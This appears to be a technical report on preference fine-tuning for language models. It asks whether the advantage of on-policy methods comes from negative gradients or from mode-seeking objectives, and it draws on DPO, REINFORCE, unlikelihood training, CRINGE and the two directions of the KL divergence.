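# Negative Gradients and Mode-Seeking Objectives as an Explanation of On-Policy Gains in Preference Fine-Tuning

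## The question and the terms it needs

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate good answers to instructions. People, or another model in their place, then choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training on these choices makes the language model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard form.

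Methods differ in where the training responses come from. Offline methods train on a fixed dataset of comparisons. Online methods have the model generate new responses during training, score them, and update the model on the scores. On-policy sampling means drawing responses from the current version of the model. Off-policy data are responses from another model, a person or an older version of the model.

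Online methods often do better than offline ones, which is odd because they usually have no extra human judgement to learn from. Their scores usually come from a reward model, a second network fitted to the same human comparisons that the offline method trains on directly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use information theory to argue that going through a reward model can only lose information about the preferences, and that sampling from the model being trained cannot create any. They also prove that online and offline methods reach the same solution if reward models and policies can represent the same set of functions and optimisation is exact.

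They then ran the experiment and still found that online training performed better. On a summarisation task with Pythia models, both arms used the same starting model, loss (DPO, described below), hyperparameters and number of gradient steps. The offline arm trained on the human comparisons. The online arm drew 25 responses per prompt, ranked them with a reward model fitted to those same comparisons, and trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked responses.

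Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) had already found much the same in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using four public datasets and IPO, a close relative of DPO. They compared runs at equal distance from the starting model, so that neither method could do better just by moving further. Online training generally performed better at a given distance and reached a higher peak on every dataset, though the difference in peaks was small on two of them.

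The advantage is not a law. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 trained offline on pairs written entirely by other models, a strong one for the good response and a weak one for the bad, on the theory that the contrast matters more than who wrote the text. But the advantage is common enough to need explaining, and there are three main candidates:

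- Fresh samples: the model learns more from feedback on responses that it currently produces than from feedback on somebody else's.
- The push-down term: many online methods explicitly lower the likelihood of bad responses, whereas plain supervised training only raises the likelihood of good ones.
- The mode-seeking shape of the objective: some objectives concentrate probability on a few high-reward responses, and training gets further that way than by spreading probability over all the good ones.

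This report examines the second and third candidates, which credit the loss. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) give serious support to the first in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They prove for a simplified model class that each round of on-policy training makes the next round's data more informative, while a learner limited to samples from the initial policy converges more slowly. They count preference samples, so their result applies most directly to settings where new responses also get new labels. Swamy and colleagues prefer a fourth account, in which judging a response is simpler than writing one, so a reward model is easier to learn than a good policy from the same data.

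### Policies, pairs and rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In this role, the model is called a policy and written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ are its parameters. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Because this product is tiny for any response of normal length, people work with its logarithm. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from which preference fine-tuning starts.

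A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_+$ and a rejected response $y_-$. To turn pairs into scores, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which says that each response has a hidden reward $r$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

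If two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. Fitting a network to the preference pairs under this assumption is ordinary binary classification, and the resulting network is the reward model.

The reward model has errors, and a policy that chases its score without restraint will find them. So the usual goal includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

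KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another (it is not symmetric, and its two directions behave differently), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This KL-regularised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses, and this is why training algorithms are needed at all.

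### The DPO loss and its gradient

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way around the reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward splits it into two parts: $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the best policy's probability for the response and the reference policy's, and a term $\beta\log Z(x)$ that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. The policy can therefore play the part of the reward model, with an implicit reward

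$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Putting this into the classification loss gives DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_+,y_-)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_+) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_-)\big)\Big].$$

The gradient shows what a training step does to the two responses:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_-) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_+)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\Big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}_{\text{raise the chosen}} - \underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}_{\text{lower the rejected}}\Big)\Big].$$

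Training steps go against the gradient, so the term in $y_+$ raises the likelihood of the chosen response and the term in $y_-$ lowers the likelihood of the rejected response. The term in $y_-$ is called the negative gradient, or push-down term. Without it, the update is weighted supervised training on chosen responses.

The weight depends on how well the policy separates the pair. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is one half. The weight falls to about 0.12 when the chosen response's implicit reward leads by 2, and below 0.01 when it leads by 5. If the rejected response leads by 2, the weight is 0.88. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 2 means that the gap between the two log-likelihoods has changed by 20 since the start. This multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by nearly 500 million, but over responses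 of 200 tokens the log-likelihood change averages only 0.1 per token.

DPO and IPO are contrastive losses, which raise the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Both act on the margin, which is the log-likelihood of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. IPO replaces DPO's logistic curve with a squared error that pulls the margin towards a fixed target, so an IPO update reverses direction if the margin overshoots. Neither loss fixes the two likelihoods separately, so the margin can grow while both fall. In that case, probability has moved to responses outside the pair.

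### REINFORCE and the baseline

The oldest and simplest of the online algorithms in use is REINFORCE. It samples a response from the current policy, looks up the reward, and changes the parameters so as to raise the response's log-likelihood in proportion to that reward, less a number $b$ called the baseline:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

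Here $\eta$ is the step size and $R$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for that response. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes two common baselines. The first is the average of all rewards so far. The second, leave-one-out, takes $k$ responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one.

If four responses have rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6, an update without a baseline pushes up the probability of all four, because every reward is positive. The leave-one-out baseline subtracts the average of the other three rewards from each reward, so the response that scored 1 gets a weight of $1 - 3.67 = -2.67$, and the others get $-1.33$, $0$ and $+4$. In general the weight is $\frac{k}{k-1}(R_i - \bar R)$, where $\bar R$ is the average reward over all $k$ responses, so the update pushes down any response that scores below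 average. REINFORCE with this baseline therefore contains a negative gradient, as DPO does, even though its loss has no explicit rejected response.

There is a catch, and it matters for any claim that push-down does the work. When the samples really come from the current policy, the baseline has no effect on the average update. Probabilities sum to one, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0,$$

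and multiplying by $b$ leaves it at zero. An all-positive update still lowers poor responses on average, since raising good ones harder takes probability away from the rest. What the baseline changes is the noise: how far the update from any one finite batch strays from that average.

This equivalence does not hold off-policy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the responses come from some other distribution, a positive baseline also pushes the policy away from that distribution, while a negative one pulls the policy towards it. The baseline then determines how much weight the negative examples get. So sampling and push-down can be set separately in the code, but the effect of one depends on how the other is set.

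PPO, long the standard algorithm for RLHF, builds on REINFORCE. It takes several update steps on each batch of responses and clips the objective so that a response has no further effect once its probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the clip took effect less than 5% of the time on average in their language-model runs, which suggests that PPO stays close to on-policy in this setting.

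### Sorting the methods

To separate these factors, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, sort methods by three properties: whether the method samples from the current policy, whether it takes more than one gradient step on a sampled response, and whether it has a negative gradient. A method has a negative gradient if it multiplies the gradient of some response's likelihood by a negative coefficient.

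| Method | On-policy sampling | Sample reuse | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes | yes |
| REINFORCE | yes | no | yes |
| DPO, IPO and variants | no | not applicable | yes |
| Supervised training on chosen responses (Pref-FT), Binary FeedMe | no | not applicable | no |
| Offline reward-weighted regression, offline best-of-N | no | not applicable | no |
| ReST, online reward-weighted regression, online best-of-N | yes | yes | no |

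The methods in the last two rows use positive-only training. They give a bad response little or no weight, and no term in the update pushes its probability down. Best-of-N samples N responses to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, and trains on it as if it were a human-written answer. ReST keeps the best few. Reward-weighted regression keeps them all and weights each by its exponentiated reward, which is never negative.

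Leave sample reuse aside and the other two properties make a square, with one familiar method in each cell.

| | Positive-only | With a push-down term |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline** | Supervised training on chosen responses | Offline DPO |
| **On-policy** | Online best-of-N | PPO |

A great deal of the folklore about RLHF compares opposite corners of this square. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the field, reports as widely observed that models with supervised training alone do worse than models that go on to a reward model and reinforcement learning, and partly credits exploration beyond the supervised data. Perhaps so. But going from supervised training to PPO switches on fresh sampling and push-down together, and the total gain cannot reveal which of them produced it. (The comparison in the overview changes the data as well, since its supervised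 models learn from demonstrations rather than from chosen responses.)

The top-left cell can be compared with PPO in two steps, through either offline DPO or online best-of-N. Going through offline DPO measures the effect of the push-down term on fixed data first, then the effect of sampling. Going through online best-of-N measures the effect of sampling first, then that of the push-down term. The total is the same either way, but the share credited to each ingredient is the same only if the two act independently. The arithmetic of the baseline is a reason to doubt that they do, and testing it requires all four cells.

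Even a single step in the square can change more than one thing. Online best-of-N picks its winners with a reward model, whereas the offline supervised method uses human labels, so the source of the labels changes along with the source of the responses. PPO differs from DPO in its loss as well as its sampling. Online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to pairs built from the current policy's own responses, is in the same cell as PPO and is a better comparison for offline DPO.

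Tajwar and colleagues argue that on-policy sampling and push-down each produce mode-seeking behaviour, so mode-seeking does not get its own axis. Offline supervised training would then be the only one of the four cells that is not mode-seeking, which fits a gap between it and the other three. This does not by itself account for Swamy and colleagues' finding that online DPO outperformed offline DPO, since both used the same loss, including the push-down term. For the loss to explain that result too, the push-down term must help more on the model's own fresh responses than on a fixed set of responses from other sources.

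## Training models away from bad text before DPO

Push-down is older than DPO and large language models. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) relates it to structured prediction methods going back to the early 2000s, which raised the scores of correct outputs and lowered the scores of wrong ones, often ones that the model itself had produced. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups used push-down to correct particular faults in neural text generators, such as repetition, dull replies, contradictions and abuse. None of them set out to separate the effect of the loss from that of the sampling, but their results bear on the question because they tried push-down on both fixed text and the model's own text, with losses that treat rare tokens very differently.

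### Unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. They trained a 16-layer Transformer on Wikipedia text with the standard objective, maximising the likelihood of each next token. They then had it continue passages using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Duplicates made up 43% of the four-word sequences in these continuations, compared with 0.5% in human text. One continuation began as a list of the languages in a song and ended by repeating the word "Portuguese" over and over.

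Their remedy adds a second term to the usual loss. At each position $t$, with correct next token $x_t$ and preceding text $x_{<t}$, they choose a set $\mathcal{C}^t$ of tokens to penalise:

$$\mathcal{L}^t = -\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\; -\; \alpha\sum_{c\,\in\,\mathcal{C}^t}\log\big(1-p_\theta(c\mid x_{<t})\big).$$

The first term is ordinary likelihood training. The second is the unlikelihood loss, weighted by $\alpha$. It is zero when the penalised tokens have zero probability and grows without limit as the probability of any one of them approaches 1. $\mathcal{C}^t$ was the set of all tokens that had already appeared in the passage, except the correct next one. This set requires no labelling, and it covers overused words as well as repeats because common words have usually appeared already.

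This token-level version trains only on human text, but the repetition occurs in text the model generates, where one mistake leads to another. A sequence-level version therefore trains on the model's own continuations. The current model is given 50 tokens of a human passage and generates 100 more, and the loss penalises each token that belongs to a repeated phrase in that continuation. Fine-tuning took only 1,500 updates, about half with this sequence-level loss and the rest with the loss from the earlier training.

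The results on held-out Wikipedia text are below. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations at once and returns the most probable. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts human text, so lower is better.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy | Same, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
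| Likelihood, then sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level unlikelihood | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

Lowering the probability of unwanted tokens in the model's own continuations had a larger effect than doing so in human passages, and it did not hurt perplexity. Crowdworkers also preferred the model trained with both kinds of unlikelihood to the baseline in 41 of 50 comparisons. They preferred the model trained with only the token-level kind, which is applied to human passages, to the baseline in 17 of 30, a difference that could be chance.

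The two versions also differ in what they penalise, so this result doesn't by itself show that on-policy push-down works better than offline push-down. The token-level loss penalises every earlier word as a possible repeat, while the sequence-level loss penalises only repeats that actually happened. The experiment also had no run that sampled continuations, kept the good ones and trained on them with likelihood alone, so it didn't test on-policy training with only positive examples.

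In a side experiment, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens in the model's own continuations instead of penalising repeats. On their validation set, this cut greedy repetition from 42.9% to 25.3%, while penalising actual repeats cut it to 13.0%. With beam search, random penalties cut repetition from 49.5% to 27.4%, and penalising repeats cut it to 1.8%. Random penalties therefore gave roughly half the benefit without any information about which tokens were at fault. Greedy text consists of the tokens the model rates most probable, so perhaps lowering the probability of any of them makes the model less likely to get stuck in a loop. However, penalising 90% of the tokens did not reduce greedy repetition.

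They also fine-tuned a pretrained model, GPT-2, on the same Wikipedia text. Training on more good examples with likelihood alone reduced greedy repetition only from 50.6% to 46.0%. Mixing in sequence-level unlikelihood, which lowers the probability of repetition in the model's own text, reduced it to 4.2%. Prediction improved less with the mixture, as perplexity fell from 20.75 to 18.49, compared with 15.82 for likelihood alone.

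### Dialogue: repetition, contradiction and dull replies

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the unlikelihood loss to conversation. To reduce repetition, they penalised repeated phrases in replies the model had written. On a dataset of long answers to questions, this cut repeated phrases from 61.7% to 5.5% and raised F1, the word overlap with human answers, from 0.13 to 0.18. To reduce overused vocabulary, they compared the model's recent word counts with human ones and penalised words in proportion to the excess. At the highest setting, the most common words fell from 49.1% of the model's output to 39.9%, almost exactly the human share. But perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4 and F1 fell from 0.199 to 0.174, so a strong penalty worsened both measures even when applied to the model's own text.

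Their contradiction experiment instead used a fixed public dataset of sentence pairs, labeled for whether the second sentence contradicts the first. They trained the model with the likelihood loss on pairs that agreed or were neutral, and with the unlikelihood loss on every token of the contradictions. Before this training, the baseline had lower perplexity on contradictions (12.5) than on neutral replies (36.7), presumably because a contradiction reuses so many of the same words. Given one of each, the baseline assigned the neutral reply the higher probability only 18% of the time, compared with 78% after training.

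Nearly all of that improvement came from the contradictions, whose perplexity rose to 248.9. The perplexity of neutral replies also rose slightly, to 39.4. It rose from 17.5 to 26.6 for one class of positive example, replies that follow from the premise but had not appeared beside it in a real conversation. The gap between good and bad text therefore widened while the good text became less likely, which can also happen with DPO. In a second version of the task, which used full conversations, the positive examples became somewhat more likely.

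The baseline was not trained on the contradiction dataset, so the experiment does not cleanly compare push-down with positive-only training on the same pairs. Still, extra positive examples are unlikely to explain the result, because the positive examples lost probability. A more serious limit is that the figures cover only sentences supplied by the researchers and do not measure how often the model contradicts itself in its own replies.

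A few months before unlikelihood training appeared, He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, had taken a route closer to reinforcement learning. They let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if reply $y$ to input $x$ is bad and 0 otherwise, and aimed to minimise its average over the model's own replies. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[c(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[c(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

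Stepping against this gradient lowers the log-likelihood of bad replies and does nothing to the others. This is REINFORCE with a reward of −1 for bad replies, 0 for the rest and no baseline. In early runs, the model also needed ordinary likelihood updates on human replies to keep its original quality.

He and Glass first targeted generic replies, which a chatbot gives to many different inputs. A model trained on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, gave its most common reply to 37.4% of test inputs. During negative training, they tracked how often the model gave each reply and lowered the probability of any that passed a frequency threshold. The most common reply's share fell to 9.8%, about the same as in the human replies, while perplexity rose only from 42.81 to 44.32. Human judges preferred the new replies more often than the old ones, but called 45% of the comparisons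 ties.

The same experiment included a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network learns to distinguish the model's replies from human ones and the model is trained to produce replies that the second network classifies as human. This made the problem worse, and the model's most common reply rose to 49% of its replies on Switchboard. He and Glass suggest that GAN training gives positive weight to the model's own samples, which is not enough to stop the model from producing them. If they are right, this is an early case of on-policy sampling failing because the objective had no term to push down the probability of bad samples. I would not rely on this example, because GANs can fail for many other reasons.

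Their second target was abuse, and the rejected text was a fixed list of 500 hand-written sentences such as "you are stupid". For each sentence, a search algorithm looked for an input that would make the current model give it a probability high enough to meet a set criterion. If the search succeeded, training lowered the sentence's probability until it no longer met the criterion. On a dataset of Ubuntu technical support chats, the search succeeded for 16.4% of the sentences before training and for none afterwards. On a separate list of similar sentences, the success rate fell from 12.6% to 2%, so the effect extended to sentences outside the training list.

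Words such as "you" and "are" appeared all over the abusive list, so the training also made them less likely in normal conversation, and He and Glass had to exempt them. In the other task, the marker that ends a reply appeared in every negative example, so the chatbot learned not to stop and produced long, ungrammatical replies. He and Glass had to cut the penalty on that marker to a tenth. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022) later objected, in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, that penalising frequent replies misses dull replies that happen to be rare and brings in rare replies that mean nothing.

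### Two ways to lower a token's probability

Unlikelihood training minimizes $-\log(1-p)$, whereas He and Glass minimize $\log p$, which is also what the push-down term in DPO does. Both losses lower the probability $p$, but by very different amounts.

A language model gives each token $i$ a score $a_i$, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax, $p_i = e^{a_i}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$. For a penalised token $c$ and any other token $i$,

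$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial a_c} = 1-p_c, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial a_i} = -p_i.$$

The chain rule then gives the gradient of the unlikelihood loss:

$$\nabla_a\big[-\log(1-p_c)\big] = \frac{p_c}{1-p_c}\,\nabla_a\log p_c.$$

So the two updates move the logits in the same direction and differ only in size. With step size $\eta$, descending $\log p_c$ lowers the penalised logit by $\eta(1-p_c)$, and descending the unlikelihood loss lowers it by $\eta p_c$. The table leaves out $\eta$. Its last column shows the average effect of descending $\log p_c$ when the token is penalised only if the model samples it, which happens with probability $p_c$.

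| Probability of the penalised token | Unlikelihood, $p$ | Descending $\log p$, $1-p$ | Descending $\log p$ on the model's own samples, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000999 |

Unlikelihood pushes hardest on tokens that the model is likely to produce and weakens as they become rare. Minimizing $\log p$ instead pushes harder as tokens become rare, with 99 times the force of unlikelihood at $p=0.01$ and 999 times at $p=0.001$. It also has no natural stopping point, because the unlikelihood loss has a minimum of zero but this objective has no lower bound, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*.

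Unlikelihood is also gentle because, at the token level, it strengthens something that positive-only training already does. Ordinary likelihood training lowers the logit of every wrong token in proportion to its probability, because the softmax normalises over all tokens. Welleck and colleagues' gradient analysis shows that adding the unlikelihood term multiplies this pressure by $1+\alpha$ for a penalised token. Unlike either method, descending $\log p$ keeps pushing hard on a token that the model has almost stopped producing.

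DPO applies that harder push to whole responses. It lowers the logit of each token in a rejected response in proportion to $1-p$, multiplied by $\beta$ and by the weight that DPO gives the pair. The weight limits the push, but it depends on how far the margin between the chosen and rejected responses has moved since training began, not on how likely the rejected response is. At the first step, every pair has the same weight, however likely the model is to produce the rejected response.

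The last column shows the average push when the model has to produce a bad token before training can push it down. A token with probability 0.01 then gets an average push of 0.0099, almost the same as the 0.01 from unlikelihood. The factor of $p$ that keeps the push on rare tokens small can therefore come from either the loss or the sampling. A fixed dataset under a $\log p$ loss has neither source, since it can contain a rare token any number of times. The loss-based explanation could therefore explain why DPO does better on fresh samples, because DPO's push-down term is also based on $\log p$ and relies on sampling to supply the factor. The calculation assumes that training can set logits freely, but in a real network one update changes many predictions at once, so the result suggests an interaction between the loss and the sampling without proving it.

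### The CRINGE loss

Neither loss says which tokens should receive the probability that it takes away. If the penalised token held more than half the probability, a small step on either loss makes every other token more likely, nonsense included. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, tried to control this by naming a replacement. At each position in a bad example, their method takes the model's $k$ most probable tokens, leaves out the bad one, and samples a replacement from the rest according to their probabilities. The loss compares the two logits:

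$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRINGE}} = \log\big(1+\exp(a_{\text{bad}}-a_{\text{replacement}})\big).$$

CRINGE's gradient lowers the bad token's logit and raises the replacement's, both in proportion to $p_{\text{bad}}/(p_{\text{bad}}+p_{\text{replacement}})$. If the bad token has probability 0.01 and the replacement 0.40, this ratio is about 0.02. So the gradient shrinks as the bad token becomes rare, as it does with unlikelihood. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that CRINGE assumes the model's most likely alternatives are good.

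The full method runs in rounds. The model trains on good and bad examples, then writes new responses to the training prompts. A classifier labels these good or bad, and the model trains again on the enlarged dataset. Adolphs and colleagues tested this on 400-million-parameter chatbots for safety and contradiction, and on 2.7-billion-parameter chatbots for open conversation. The first two columns below give the share of replies that a classifier passed, and the third gives F1 against human replies.

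| Training | Safe replies | Replies without contradiction | Open conversation, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 59.4% | 79.3% | 14.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% | 17.5 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% | 17.8 |
| CRINGE, with the model's own labelled replies | 99.9% | 96.5% | 17.8 |

Moving from unlikelihood to one round of CRINGE changes the loss but not the examples. The next step keeps the loss and adds the model's own replies. Changing the loss gave the larger gain on all three tasks. On open conversation, adding the replies gave no gain on average, because it helped on familiar topics and hurt on new ones. I take this as modest support for the view that how the loss lowers the probability of bad text itself matters. The support is only modest because a score of 94.5% leaves little room for a further gain, and because the later round adds good examples and more training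 along with the bad examples.

The 99.9% is also likely inflated, because the same classifier labelled the training replies and scored the final ones in the safety task. CRINGE also did better than the alternatives when scored with Perspective, an outside toxicity detector.

### Whose text the methods pushed down

By 2022, then, the literature already had push-down with and without the model's own samples, often within a single paper.

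| Method | Text pushed down | From the model in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level unlikelihood | Earlier words of a human passage | No |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | The current model's continuations | Yes |
| Dialogue unlikelihood for repetition, copying and vocabulary | The model's replies | Yes |
| Dialogue unlikelihood for contradictions | Labelled sentence pairs | No |
| Negative training on frequent replies | The current model's replies | Yes |
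| Negative training on abuse | A hand-written list | No |
| CRINGE, first round | A labelled dataset | No |
| CRINGE, later round | The dataset plus the model's earlier replies | Partly |

The "No" rows show that push-down can work without fresh samples. The "Yes" rows contain some of the strongest results, but most of those experiments introduced push-down and sampling together and compared them only with likelihood training on human text, so their results don't separate the two effects. Researchers mostly treated the model's own text as the obvious place to find its faults, which is sensible if the goal is to fix them. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) then brought the sequence-level method into reinforcement learning, where sampling from the model is standard.

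### From bad examples to preference pairs

All these methods need a person or a rule to label text as bad. A preference pair only marks one response as worse than another, and the worse one may still be decent. Lowering its probability indefinitely makes little sense, so a loss for preference pairs needs some way to limit the decrease.

From the late 1990s, ranking researchers trained support vector machines, a kind of classifier, to score the preferred item above the other by some margin. SLiC-HF, a 2023 method, takes this approach with language models. A hard-margin loss has the form $\max(0,\,\delta-M)$, where $M$ is the log-likelihood margin between the chosen and rejected responses. It raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one at full strength until the margin reaches $\delta$, then stops. DPO stops gradually instead, and measures how much the margin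 has changed from the reference policy. Both losses use log-likelihoods, so their push on a rejected token is scaled by $1-p$ rather than by $p$, the gentler factor in unlikelihood training.

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, a few months after DPO. They multiplied the CRINGE loss by a gate, $\sigma\big((b-M)/\tau\big)$, which closes as the margin $M$ grows. The parameter $b$ sets the margin at which the gate closes, and $\tau$ sets how gradually it closes. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 human preference pairs with each loss. The scores below are win rates against an older OpenAI model, judged by a language model. The starting model scored 36.7%.

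| Loss | Fixed pairs only | With pairs from the model's own responses added |
|---|---|---|
| CRINGE, no gate | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| CRINGE, hard margin | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| CRINGE, gradual gate | 52.0% | 54.7% |

In the first column, the data stay fixed and the win rate varies by six points among losses that all contain push-down. So the effect of a negative gradient depends on more than its presence, and knowing when to stop pushing matters a good deal. DPO also did well on repetition, the fault that started this literature. When Xu and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2 on pairs of its own outputs, one with repeated phrases and one without, it brought repetition close to the human level.

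For the second column, the model from the first round wrote four responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair, and training restarted from the original model with both sets of pairs. Scores rose by 1.8 to 3.4 points across the four losses. The new prompts may explain part of that gain. But all four losses already had a push-down term in the first column, so the presence of that term cannot explain why the model's own responses still helped.

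## Theory of mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

Tajwar and colleagues argue that on-policy sampling produces mode-seeking behavior, as negative gradients do. Mode-seeking could therefore explain the gain from fresh samples, which negative gradients alone can't explain. Their argument rests on the difference between the two directions of the KL divergence.

### Two directions of one divergence

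Let $q$ be the target distribution and $p$ the model. Then

$$\text{forward KL: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The forward and reverse KL divergences are both zero when the model and target distributions match and positive otherwise. The forward KL averages over responses that the target produces, so it becomes large if the model almost never gives a response that the target makes likely. Lambert explains that this encourages the model to spread its probability over all the major modes, or peaks, of the target. The reverse KL averages over responses that the model produces, so it heavily penalises responses that the target makes unlikely but only slightly penalises leaving out a good response.

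Suppose a prompt has one bad response and two good ones, with target probabilities of 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. The table compares two imperfect models.

| Model | Bad | Good A | Good B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Committed | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

The forward KL is lower for the spread-out model, even though it gives the bad response 40% of the time, while the reverse KL is lower for the committed model, even though it almost never gives good response B. Preference benchmarks usually score one response per prompt, so the committed model would also do better on them. A mode-seeking objective is therefore a plausible explanation for higher scores.

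### What each kind of training minimises

The KL-regularised objective contains an explicit reverse KL to the reference policy. The whole objective, reward included, is also a reverse KL to the optimal policy $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy reweighted by exponentiated reward. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, credit this result to Korbak and colleagues (2022). To derive it, substitute the expression for the reward on which DPO is built, $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$:

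$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})
&=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\log Z-\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big]\\
&=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z.
\end{aligned}$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so maximising the regularised reward is exactly the same as minimising the reverse KL to $\pi^*$.

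Supervised training on a fixed dataset goes the other way. Lemma 6.3 of Tajwar and colleagues covers any method that draws responses from the reference policy, gives each a non-negative weight $F$, and maximises their weighted log-likelihood. Define $\tilde\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}F/Z_F$, where $Z_F$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The loss is then

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[F(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=Z_F\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+\text{constant},$$

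which is a forward KL. If the weight is $\exp(r/\beta)$, as in reward-weighted regression, $\tilde\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Offline reward-weighted regression and KL-regularised reinforcement learning then have the same target and differ only in the direction of the divergence.

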